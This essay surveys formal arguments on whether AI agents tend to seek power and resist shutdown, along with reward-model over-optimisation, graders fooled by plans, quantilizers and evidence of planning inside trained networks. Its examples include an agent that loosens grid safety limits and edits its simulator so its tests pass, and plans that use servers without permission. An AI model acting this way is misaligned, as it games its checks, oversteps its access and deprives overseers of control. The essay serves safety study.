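POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

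Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent can move from *s* to any of *n* states and stay there forever. It will pick the state with the highest reward, which is on average *n*/(*n* + 1). So POWER is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

A small example with four outcomes shows why open options are often useful. An agent can take one action that leads to outcome W, or another that lets it choose later between X, Y and Z. If the outcomes have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, W is best in six of the 24 possible orders, and X, Y or Z is best in the other eighteen. A perfect maximiser therefore takes the second action in three quarters of the orders. The probability is also three quarters if the values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, since each outcome is then equally likely to be the best.

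Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for much more complicated environments. Roughly, suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after one include a relabelled copy of the options after the other. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. A related theorem covers shutdown for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. If shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, and there are other states where it could remain, then most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

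(A more powerful state isn't always a better one to visit. In one of their small environments, a move to a state with POWER 3/4 is optimal only a third of the time, while a move to a state with POWER 2/3 is optimal the other two thirds. For most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour.)

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply only to perfect agents in finite environments. The researchers only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when agents that seek power also take it from others.

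### What "retargetable" means

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. They replaced it with a condition on how a system's choices respond when somebody changes its goal. Let θ (theta) stand for whatever sets the goal, such as the list of values for W, X, Y and Z. Let p(first | θ) be the probability that the system takes the first action under that goal. The system is *retargetable* from the first action to the second if there is a single rearrangement φ (phi) of the values that always reverses a preference for the first:

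if p(first | θ) > p(second | θ), then p(second | φθ) > p(first | φθ)

A perfect maximiser meets this condition. It takes the first action only when W has the highest value, and swapping W's value with that of X, Y or Z then makes it take the second. So each order that favours the first action has three partners that favour the second, and no two orders share a partner. Turner and Tadepalli proved more generally that if *n* rearrangements work in this way, at least *n* times as many orders favour the second action as favour the first. A system that takes the first action whatever the values are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

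Many poor decision-makers are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include systems that pick good outcomes only somewhat more often than bad ones, and even a system that always picks the worst outcome. In the four-outcome example, the worst outcome is also among X, Y and Z three times in four. The theorem therefore depends mostly on how many outcomes each action can lead to, and little on the decision-maker's skill.

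A satisficer's tendency to seek power can be quite weak. Turner and Tadepalli use a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple) worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Their satisficer picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 3. In two of the six orders, death is worth 0, so it always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both qualify, so it picks each half the time. Averaged over all six orders, it survives two times in three, the same as if it picked at random from all three outcomes.

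Systems that value final outcomes favour power in the sense that worries people, but systems that value the moves themselves do not. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. A system that values moves will usually die, because one of the four fatal moves will usually have the highest value. If the system values final outcomes instead, it will usually climb down, because most outcomes require the player to be alive.

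A learning system can also fail the condition because it never discovers the options. DQN, a learning program published by DeepMind in 2015, didn't explore *Montezuma's Revenge* enough to learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere could not make it leave. Suppose instead that a program can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room holds only a key. The program stays if the key is worth more than the sword, and leaves if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. That seems plausible, since a method is more useful if it can train systems for many different tasks.

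### How the proposals change the choice

Turner and colleagues had already described an agent that knows too little to use the options it has. It can go left, where random actions quickly reveal two outcomes, or right, where there are three outcomes but two of them each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). A perfect agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trying random actions will practically never find those two outcomes, so it can do more on the left.

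The same problem can affect a search that compares its options correctly. Suppose the system in the four-outcome example can't examine all the outcomes, so it draws *k* random proposals and takes the action that leads to the best outcome among them. Each proposal is W with probability 90 percent, and X, Y and Z share the remaining 10 percent equally.

With one proposal, the system takes the second action 10 percent of the time, because it has nothing to compare. With three proposals, the calculation is:

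- All three are W, with probability 0.729. The system takes the first action.
- Two are W and one is not, with probability 0.243. The system takes the second action half the time.
- One is W and two are not, with probability 0.027. The system takes the second action about 61 percent of the time. (The two might be the same outcome.)
- None is W, with probability 0.001. The system takes the second action.

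The total for the second action is about 14 percent, and it rises towards 75 percent as *k* grows. The table compares this search with one that proposes all four outcomes equally often and one that proposes X, Y and Z 30 percent of the time each.

| Proposals examined (*k*) | 90% of proposals are W | All four equally likely | 10% of proposals are W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 14% | 75% | 89% |
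| 10 | 36% | 75% | 83% |
| 30 | 62% | 75% | 76% |
| 100 | 74% | 75% | 75% |

All three searches have the same objective, but with three proposals they take the second action 14, 75 and 89 percent of the time. Turner and Tadepalli cover systems that pick the best of *k* options only when the search draws its options evenly, as in the middle column. That search takes the second action 75 percent of the time even at *k* = 1, where it isn't optimising anything.

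The search that mostly proposes W isn't retargetable when it examines only a few proposals. With three, it is more likely to take the first action even when W is the worst of the four outcomes. It starts to meet the condition at *k* = 21. If it never proposed X, Y or Z, it would never take the second action, however many proposals it examined.

Imperfect optimisation doesn't by itself remove the tendency to favour power. A weak search mostly reproduces the biases of whatever generates its proposals. If a language model's proposals often include renting servers, a weak search over them may favour computing power more than a perfect maximiser would.

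### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many agents would therefore pursue them.
3. Many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

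Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The catastrophe argument depends on the third claim, and he thinks the theorems are far from proving it.

He first objects that Turner and colleagues' result is mostly about agents resisting shutdown. Such resistance would make an agent harder to stop if it were trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the agent would try. Turner and colleagues define power as just the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want more of it for a good purpose, such as saving whales.

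Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it might do nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem about open options implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-outcome example, we could replace W with ten different ways of counting sheep. If all thirteen outcomes have independent values, a perfect maximiser takes the second action only three times in thirteen, or 23 percent of the time. By this reasoning, designers could reduce the danger by adding harmless states.

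Thorstad is sympathetic to the reply that a clever agent would treat all ten kinds of sheep-counting as practically the same, but points out that this reply undermines the original argument. If ten states can be worth no more than one, the number of states doesn't show how attractive shutdown is.

This is a serious objection to the counting, because the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world. A defender could plausibly reply that owning a data centre allows outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, while counting sheep does not. But that reply relies on knowledge of computers and of likely goals, which the theorems don't supply.

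Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Training likewise doesn't assign values at random.

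Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so nobody should treat it as arbitrary, but they thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is about how reliably training produces the intended values, which the theorems don't address.

Thorstad is fairly hopeful about language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes one, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task, when nobody asks it to judge its plan.

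### Gallow and Tarsney

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents with random goals would share some instrumental goals, but that seeking power isn't one of them. Thorstad reports that Gallow accepts that such agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering people could close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Preferring to have options also differs from being driven to preserve them. A traveller may pay extra for a flexible ticket without doing anything to protect it. Gallow concludes that deriving dangerous power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about what the agents want.

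Gallow adds that a careless definition of "power" can make the claim true but uninteresting. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, of course it is useful.

Tarsney wrote partly to answer Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He thinks the claim that most goals favour power contains "a non-trivial grain of truth". The agents he considers maximise expected utility, and their goals are random in a broad sense: no outcome has an advantage over any other, no pattern of values is ruled out, and hardly any agent is indifferent to everything. He counts a position as giving an agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

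Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of options in every direction, almost every agent will choose it. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come closest to extending options in this way. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent's present hardware lets it give any one of them a 60 percent chance, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. With more hardware, it can give whichever outcome it wants an 80 percent chance, leaving 10 percent for each of the others.

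Tarsney replies that this is more than the triviality Gallow complained about, because such agents will also run some risk to get the better position. If only one outcome is worth anything to an agent, the extra hardware raises its chance of success from 60 to 80 percent. It would therefore accept up to a 25 percent risk that the attempt fails and leads to an outcome it considers worthless. For an agent that is happy with two of the three outcomes, the chance of success rises from 80 to 90 percent, so it would accept a risk of only about 11 percent.

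Tarsney agrees with the critics that the result may not predict much. Real choices usually close some options while opening others, and then it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. In one of his examples, with four possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it in the first position, but has a 5/6 chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case like this.

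The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly any other position is as useful, so most agents would find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many strong rivals, where grabbing power is dangerous and takes a lot of resources, Tarsney thinks the theorem might be relatively uninformative about what AI agents will do.

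His agents choose perfectly, so he doesn't show what a limited search would do. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he notes that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

### From open options to the world's resources

Preferring to keep options open is very different from taking over the world's resources. The theorems count how many goals favour power, which can differ greatly from how strongly those goals favour it.

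Suppose an agent has 99 possible outcomes, with values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The best of them is worth 0.99 on average. The agent could try to swap them for a million others, the best of which is worth almost exactly 1. For about 99.99 percent of goals, the best outcome is among the million. But the gain is only about 0.01, so if a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing, it shouldn't accept a risk of more than about 1 percent. A small chance of being caught is therefore enough to deter expansion, even though almost every goal favours it.

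The result is very different if good outcomes are rare. Suppose each outcome has a one in a million chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless. The 99 outcomes then give the agent about a 0.01 percent chance of a good one, while the million give it about 63 percent. With almost nothing to lose, it would accept nearly any risk. An agent looking for one particular proof might be in this position, but one delivering parcels probably isn't. Both agents favour more options, so counting goals can't distinguish them.

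Even a strong preference for resources need not harm anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each of them has absolute power in his sense, and nobody has lost any. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way. Computing hardware invites more conflict than the pizza does, because a chip that is checking one agent's proof can't also process a hospital's records. Still, an agent that gains little from more than ten servers has little reason to take the hospital's, unless the hospital's servers are the easiest to get.

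## How the strength of selection changes the danger

A search can also do harm without taking any hardware, by returning an answer that scores well but turns out badly. Searching less hard makes such an answer less likely, but it also makes a very good answer less likely, so it helps only if the chance of a bad answer falls faster than the chance of a very good one.

### Answers that fool the test

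In his essay on siren worlds, Stuart Armstrong imagines a malicious AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people. If people approve of a world, it comes into being. The AI would design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering wherever people don't look. Armstrong then argues that the danger doesn't depend on the AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world will reach them.

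He also describes *marketing worlds*, which win because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors, though nothing in them is deliberately hidden. Suppose one world contains free and happy people, and another contains puppets that can be made to do or say anything. The puppets will probably do better on any test of how happy people seem.

A reader objected that good things tend to come together. For example, if you ask for the fastest and most efficient car, you get an aerodynamic one without having to mention its shape. This is right about cars, because a road test measures speed itself. If the judges saw only photographs, they might pick a car that looks fast but has no engine.

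The danger depends on how many candidates the search examines. Suppose one world in a thousand is good, and one in a billion is an impostor, a bad world that outscores all the good ones. A search of 10,000 random worlds finds about ten good ones and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including an impostor. A search of ten billion finds about ten impostors and almost certainly picks one. Armstrong's argument has this form. Nobody knows the two rates, so nobody knows how much search is safe. He suggested keeping the set of worlds small and relevant, for example by comparing only those that could follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, about 33 million worlds.

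Alex Turner, who led the work on the power theorems, and Garrett Baker made a related argument in 2022 about systems in which one part proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. If the system aims only at a high grade, it will look for plans that trick the grader. They compare it to a child who cares only about his mother's rating of his behaviour. At first he works hard at school. A far cleverer version of him studies how she forms her ratings and discovers that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would raise her rating from 9 to ten million. A child who cared about the work itself would have no reason to look for the symbols.

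Turner and Baker think this happens even with simple goals, such as moving a single strawberry, if the search covers enough plans. They accept that small searches rarely cause much trouble. In a later discussion, someone said that picking the best of 20 local childminders is probably fine, while picking the best of all possible arrangements of matter in eight cubic metres is really dangerous.

One possible answer is to improve the grader as the proposer improves, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker reply that this advantage disappears when the proposer knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* adds that a system is more likely to exploit a grader whose output is used to train it than one that only monitors it.

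Another reader pointed out that an agent clever enough to find plans that fool the grader could predict that searching all plans would return one, and choose a different method. That would help an agent that cares about strawberries, but an agent that cares only about the grade has no reason to change its method, because a plan that fools the grader is what it is looking for.

### Picking the best of *n*

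A small model shows when more search helps. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and both are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The search examines *n* candidates and returns the one with the highest score:

| Candidates (*n*) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value if scores had no error |
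|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On average, half of the winner's score is error. The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for normal errors, is:

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and the two variances are equal. Under these assumptions, the winner of a larger search falls further short of its score but is still a better candidate than the winner of a smaller search, so searching less hard only makes the answers worse.

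The result changes if huge errors are more common. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x* for every *x* above 1, so that one candidate in a million has an error above a million. With 100 candidates, the largest error is usually much larger than the next largest, and differences in true value are far too small to make up for that, so the winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error. The winner's true value averages about 0.02 at *n* = 100 and 0.000002 at *n* = 1,000,000, so the larger search does almost no better than picking at random.

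Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a class of *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning errors whose extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. (Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their rule accepts any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. When the error is independent of the true value, the gain in true value vanishes as the threshold rises if the error has a somewhat smooth heavy tail that is much heavier than the true value's. If the error's tail is light enough, the gain grows without limit, provided the true values have no upper bound.

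Even when the scoring error is heavy-tailed, the winner's true value falls only to the average for a random candidate. A stronger search returns something worse than that only if high scores go together with low true values, as they do in siren worlds.

### Experiments on reward models

Companies train language models partly with *reward models*, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when selection by such a model becomes stronger. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then used a small model to pick the best of *n* answers and checked the winner's gold score.

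The gold score rose at first and then fell. It closely followed this formula:

gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The quantity *d* measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the language model normally writes. Its square is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the gain peaked at *n* = 1,000, it would return to zero at about 50 billion answers, according to the formula. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

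Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. The problem was smaller with larger reward models and with more training data. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since they would let the gold score keep rising.

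Training methods that don't use a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a formula from Gao and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models for heavy tails. Most of the tests suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about the worst case in their theorem. However, their reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true value, and they think real errors probably aren't.

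More recent work asks how much selection a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the largest allowed KL divergence. For best-of-*n* selection, *K* is roughly ln *n* − 1. So the number of answers worth examining grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, and a search that goes much further mostly selects for mistakes.

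They tested the part about data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log *M* by only 1.4. The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold scores for their smallest reward model, but plain log *M* explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two formulas. It does rule out gains that grow in proportion to the data. In all these experiments with gold models, an AI replaced human judges, and the worst outcome was a poor piece of text.

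### A very capable agent with a fixed score

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to agents that act. In one example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the grid shuts down parts of itself, so the agent loosens the limits, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A random program would be harmless here because nobody would accept its code.

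Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a safe score must contain. In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability *s*, and the agent can reach it with probability *a*. Nobody knows in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. For a perfect maximiser to end up somewhere safe with probability *v*, the score must contain at least this many bits:

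(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

The factor 1/*a* is there because the agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the score has to identify many alternatives.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent can reach one in a billion, and we want safety half the time. The expression in square brackets is then about 4, and the score needs at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information for human judges to provide, but little compared with the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly larger, because describing even one safe future for the grid software might take terabytes. The simple case also assumes that the agent can't learn anything about one outcome from another. They relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups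 of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

They also prove that limited optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, even a little information is enough for some score and some strength of optimisation to beat the best uninformed behaviour. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees that a useful strength exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Satisficers

Armstrong suggested choosing at random among acceptable worlds instead of looking for the highest score. A commenter proposed taking the first acceptable one. Both are forms of satisficing. In the earlier example, where one world in a thousand is good and one in a billion is an impostor, the first world to pass is an impostor about one time in a million, however many worlds the search could have examined.

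This protection weakens as the standard rises. If only one world in a billion is good enough to meet the standard, half of the worlds that pass merely look good enough.

Armstrong also objects that a satisficer that can act could meet almost any standard by building a maximiser with the same goal. Choosing at random among acceptable plans helps only if few of those plans involve a maximiser. That seems likely if the goal is to make ten paperclips, since ordinary plans are good enough. But if the goal is to cure all cancers within a year, a large share of the plans that work might begin with building an extremely powerful AI.

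### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which comes with a guarantee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) announced her paper in *New paper* (2015). One of her examples is an AI that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one at random, weighted by how common each is in the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.001, it picks a trade that ranks in the top thousandth of human trades by expected score.

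Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/*q*, and the others drop to zero. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, and:

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

This holds even if the score is badly wrong, as long as harm is never negative. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a billion uses and *q* is 0.001, the risk is at most one in a million per use. The risk reaches that limit when all the disastrous actions are in the top-scoring thousandth. After a million independent uses at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent.

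Designers can lower the risk by choosing a larger *q*, but the answers get worse. With the normally distributed values and errors from the best-of-*n* example, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average true value | Highest possible risk per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 1 in a million |
| 0.000001 | 3.5 | 1 in a thousand |

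Going from a thousandth to a millionth improves the average answer by less than half and multiplies the highest possible risk by a thousand.

The quantilizer's guarantee is stronger than a limit on KL divergence, which developers often use to keep a model close to its original behaviour. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while one rare action becomes far more common. Raising an action's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two answers. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 could raise the same probability to one in a million at most.

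The danger also depends on whether the quantilizer picks whole plans or single steps. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and the trusted distribution gives each step a probability of one in a thousand, so the whole plan has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A quantilizer that picks whole plans with *q* = 0.001 raises this to at most 10⁻¹². If it picks each step separately with the same *q*, and the harmful step always ranks highest, it is certain to carry out the whole plan.

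The harder problem is finding a distribution to trust. Turner and Baker ask which distribution that would be, and whether any fraction of it would consist mostly of plans that work. Human behaviour is a natural choice, but a quantilizer that samples from it can't take an action that people never take. That rules out strange disasters, and also any cure that nobody would have thought of trying.

### What a limit on computation does

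A limit on computation can bound the risk of disaster as a quantilizer does. If a search can try only 1,000 random proposals, the chance that any of them is disastrous is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single proposal, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001. In the normal example, the chosen proposal's true value is also nearly the same, 2.3 for the limited search and 2.4 for the quantilizer.

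But the bound is useful only if disastrous proposals are rare to begin with. A quantilizer's designers have to choose a distribution they trust, while a limit on computation works with whatever the program proposes.

The number of candidates measures the strength of selection only if the search draws them at random. Kwa and colleagues ran a guided search for eight hours on a single graphics processor, repeatedly changing parts of a text to raise its score from a reward model. A language model writing normally would have had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² of producing the search's highest-scoring text, so nobody could have found that text by random sampling. (Its score was not especially high, and ordinary sampling could have found other texts that scored as well.) A search with little computation may therefore still go far outside the usual range of answers.

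Even when the proposals are random, examining fewer of them may not help much. Suppose one in a hundred of a language model's plans for a calculation uses servers without permission, and those plans score highest. A search that examines 100 plans has a 63 percent chance of finding such a plan and choosing it. Halving the number to 50 lowers the chance only to about 40 percent.

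## What search programs and AI agents have done

If strong search alone led to seizing resources, the strongest search programs should show signs of it. If seizing resources also requires a score that depends on events in the world and outputs that can affect them, the signs should appear in AI agents instead. The evidence so far fits the second prediction much better, although the agents mostly sought something other than computing power.

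### Search that stayed inside its task

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A free program on an ordinary laptop now plays far better than either, and nobody has reported a chess engine doing anything except choosing moves.

A chess engine has an exact model of a small world that contains only the board and the rules. It scores moves by how the game will go, and its outputs are legal moves. The computer it runs on isn't in the model, so no line of play it considers can lead to a faster computer. More search makes the moves better and sometimes stranger, but they are still moves in the game. In Go, for example, AlphaGo played a move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

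Chess engines manage their own searches, like the software Bostrom described. A modern engine divides its clock time between its moves, and usually searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing. But its total time is fixed. Human players who are short of time sometimes repeat a position to get closer to the fortieth move, when many tournaments add time to the clock. An ordinary engine has no reason to do this, because its score for a position doesn't depend on the time left.

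We would expect all of this from Skalse's distinction between solvers and agents. The engines are weaker evidence about Bostrom's argument, because it assumes software whose plans can include steps outside the machine.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a harder case because it searched for ways to use the computers it depends on more efficiently. Engineers give it a program, mark the parts it may change and write a test that scores each version. Language models then suggest edits, and the versions that score best become starting points for further edits.

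One AlphaEvolve search produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind, the rule recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another search made one calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23 percent faster, which shortened the training by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve gets its suggestions from Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of the models it uses.

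AlphaEvolve is closer to an agent than a chess engine is. Its language models contain a lot of knowledge about computers, and its score can depend on how fast code runs on real hardware. It searched for ways to free up computing power because engineers had made that the objective. But engineers had to check and install the code it found, and no candidate program could give AlphaEvolve a larger share of the machines.

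The search found more computing power, and people were happy to install the results. Those who expect runaway growth can cite both facts, but the gains were small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 percent, and nobody knows how many such cuts remain to be found.

### Whether trained networks search internally

People wrote the search loop and the score for both chess engines and AlphaEvolve. Hubinger and colleagues worried about searches that nobody wrote. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* they argued that training might produce a network that runs a search of its own, with an objective that differs from the one its designers trained it on. Their main reason for expecting this is an argument about compression:

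1. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour.
2. Training tends to favour a simpler network over a more complicated one that performs equally well.
3. A search with a simple objective can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The rules of chess and the instruction "find a move that leads to a win" fit on a few pages, while a list of the best reply in every position would be larger than any library.
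4. Training will therefore tend to favour networks that search.

Ivan Vendrov replied in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average to sort twenty items. Human programmers like short programs because they save programmers time. But when designers train a neural network, they fix the amount of computation per answer in advance, and training favors the best approximate solution within that limit. Any computation used for search is unavailable for better rules of thumb.

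Vendrov's example applies the argument from limited hardware to the inside of a network. The network has 50 steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or five billion in total. If judging one chess position takes a million of these operations, the network could judge 5,000 positions, enough to check every sequence of two half-moves but not three. It would probably play better if it used the same computation to recognise patterns.

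In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate the judgements of the chess program Stockfish. Without a search program around it, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. This fits Vendrov's view, although it doesn't rule out that the network searches internally.

Vendrov was arguing only against inner search, so a network might still pursue a goal without it, as a thermostat does by comparing the current temperature with its target. He did expect training to produce search in tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving random mazes, and he allowed that future training methods might favour short programs more strongly.

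Much of the discussion that followed was about what "search" means. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. One commenter meant any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution, and pointed out that people solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and finding analogies. Another doubted that ruling out search in Vendrov's narrower sense would tell us much about safety. That seems right, because a network that could predict which of three options leads to more computing power would be worrying even if it never considered any others.

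Since then, researchers have looked inside trained networks. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network can suggest a move without any search. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied this network on puzzles where the best line of play is clear. A simple classifier could use the numbers inside the network to identify the best move two turns later with 92 percent accuracy. When the researchers altered the numbers for the square where that later move would end, the network became much worse at choosing its immediate move. Altering the numbers for most other squares had little effect. In 2025 Diogo Cruz reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and about more than one line of play.

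The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. A network trained on the game by trial and error, with no planning code, learned to plan. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found internal signals for where the network was going to push each box, and they could change what it did by changing these signals. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced part of the planning process, in which the network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps so another path can develop.

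In an earlier 2024 study of the same kind of network, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles before starting a hard puzzle. It gets a fixed amount of computation per move, so moving around without pushing anything gives it more time to plan. When they gave it extra computation before its first move, most of the early circling disappeared.

This is a small example of an open budget. The network takes actions that do nothing except give it more computation, even though each step reduces its reward. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and the network needs no concept of a computer to do it. Training reinforced walking in circles because it led to more solved puzzles. The game's limit on the number of moves also limits how much computation the network can get this way.

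Language models plan too, at least sometimes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Later that year, another team gave the same task to a much smaller Google model, Gemma 2 2B, and found that it improvised word by word.

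So Vendrov was probably right that networks don't run large brute-force searches internally, but some do work out future steps and choose accordingly. None of these experiments found an objective beyond the game or the poem.

### Two agents that misused computing power

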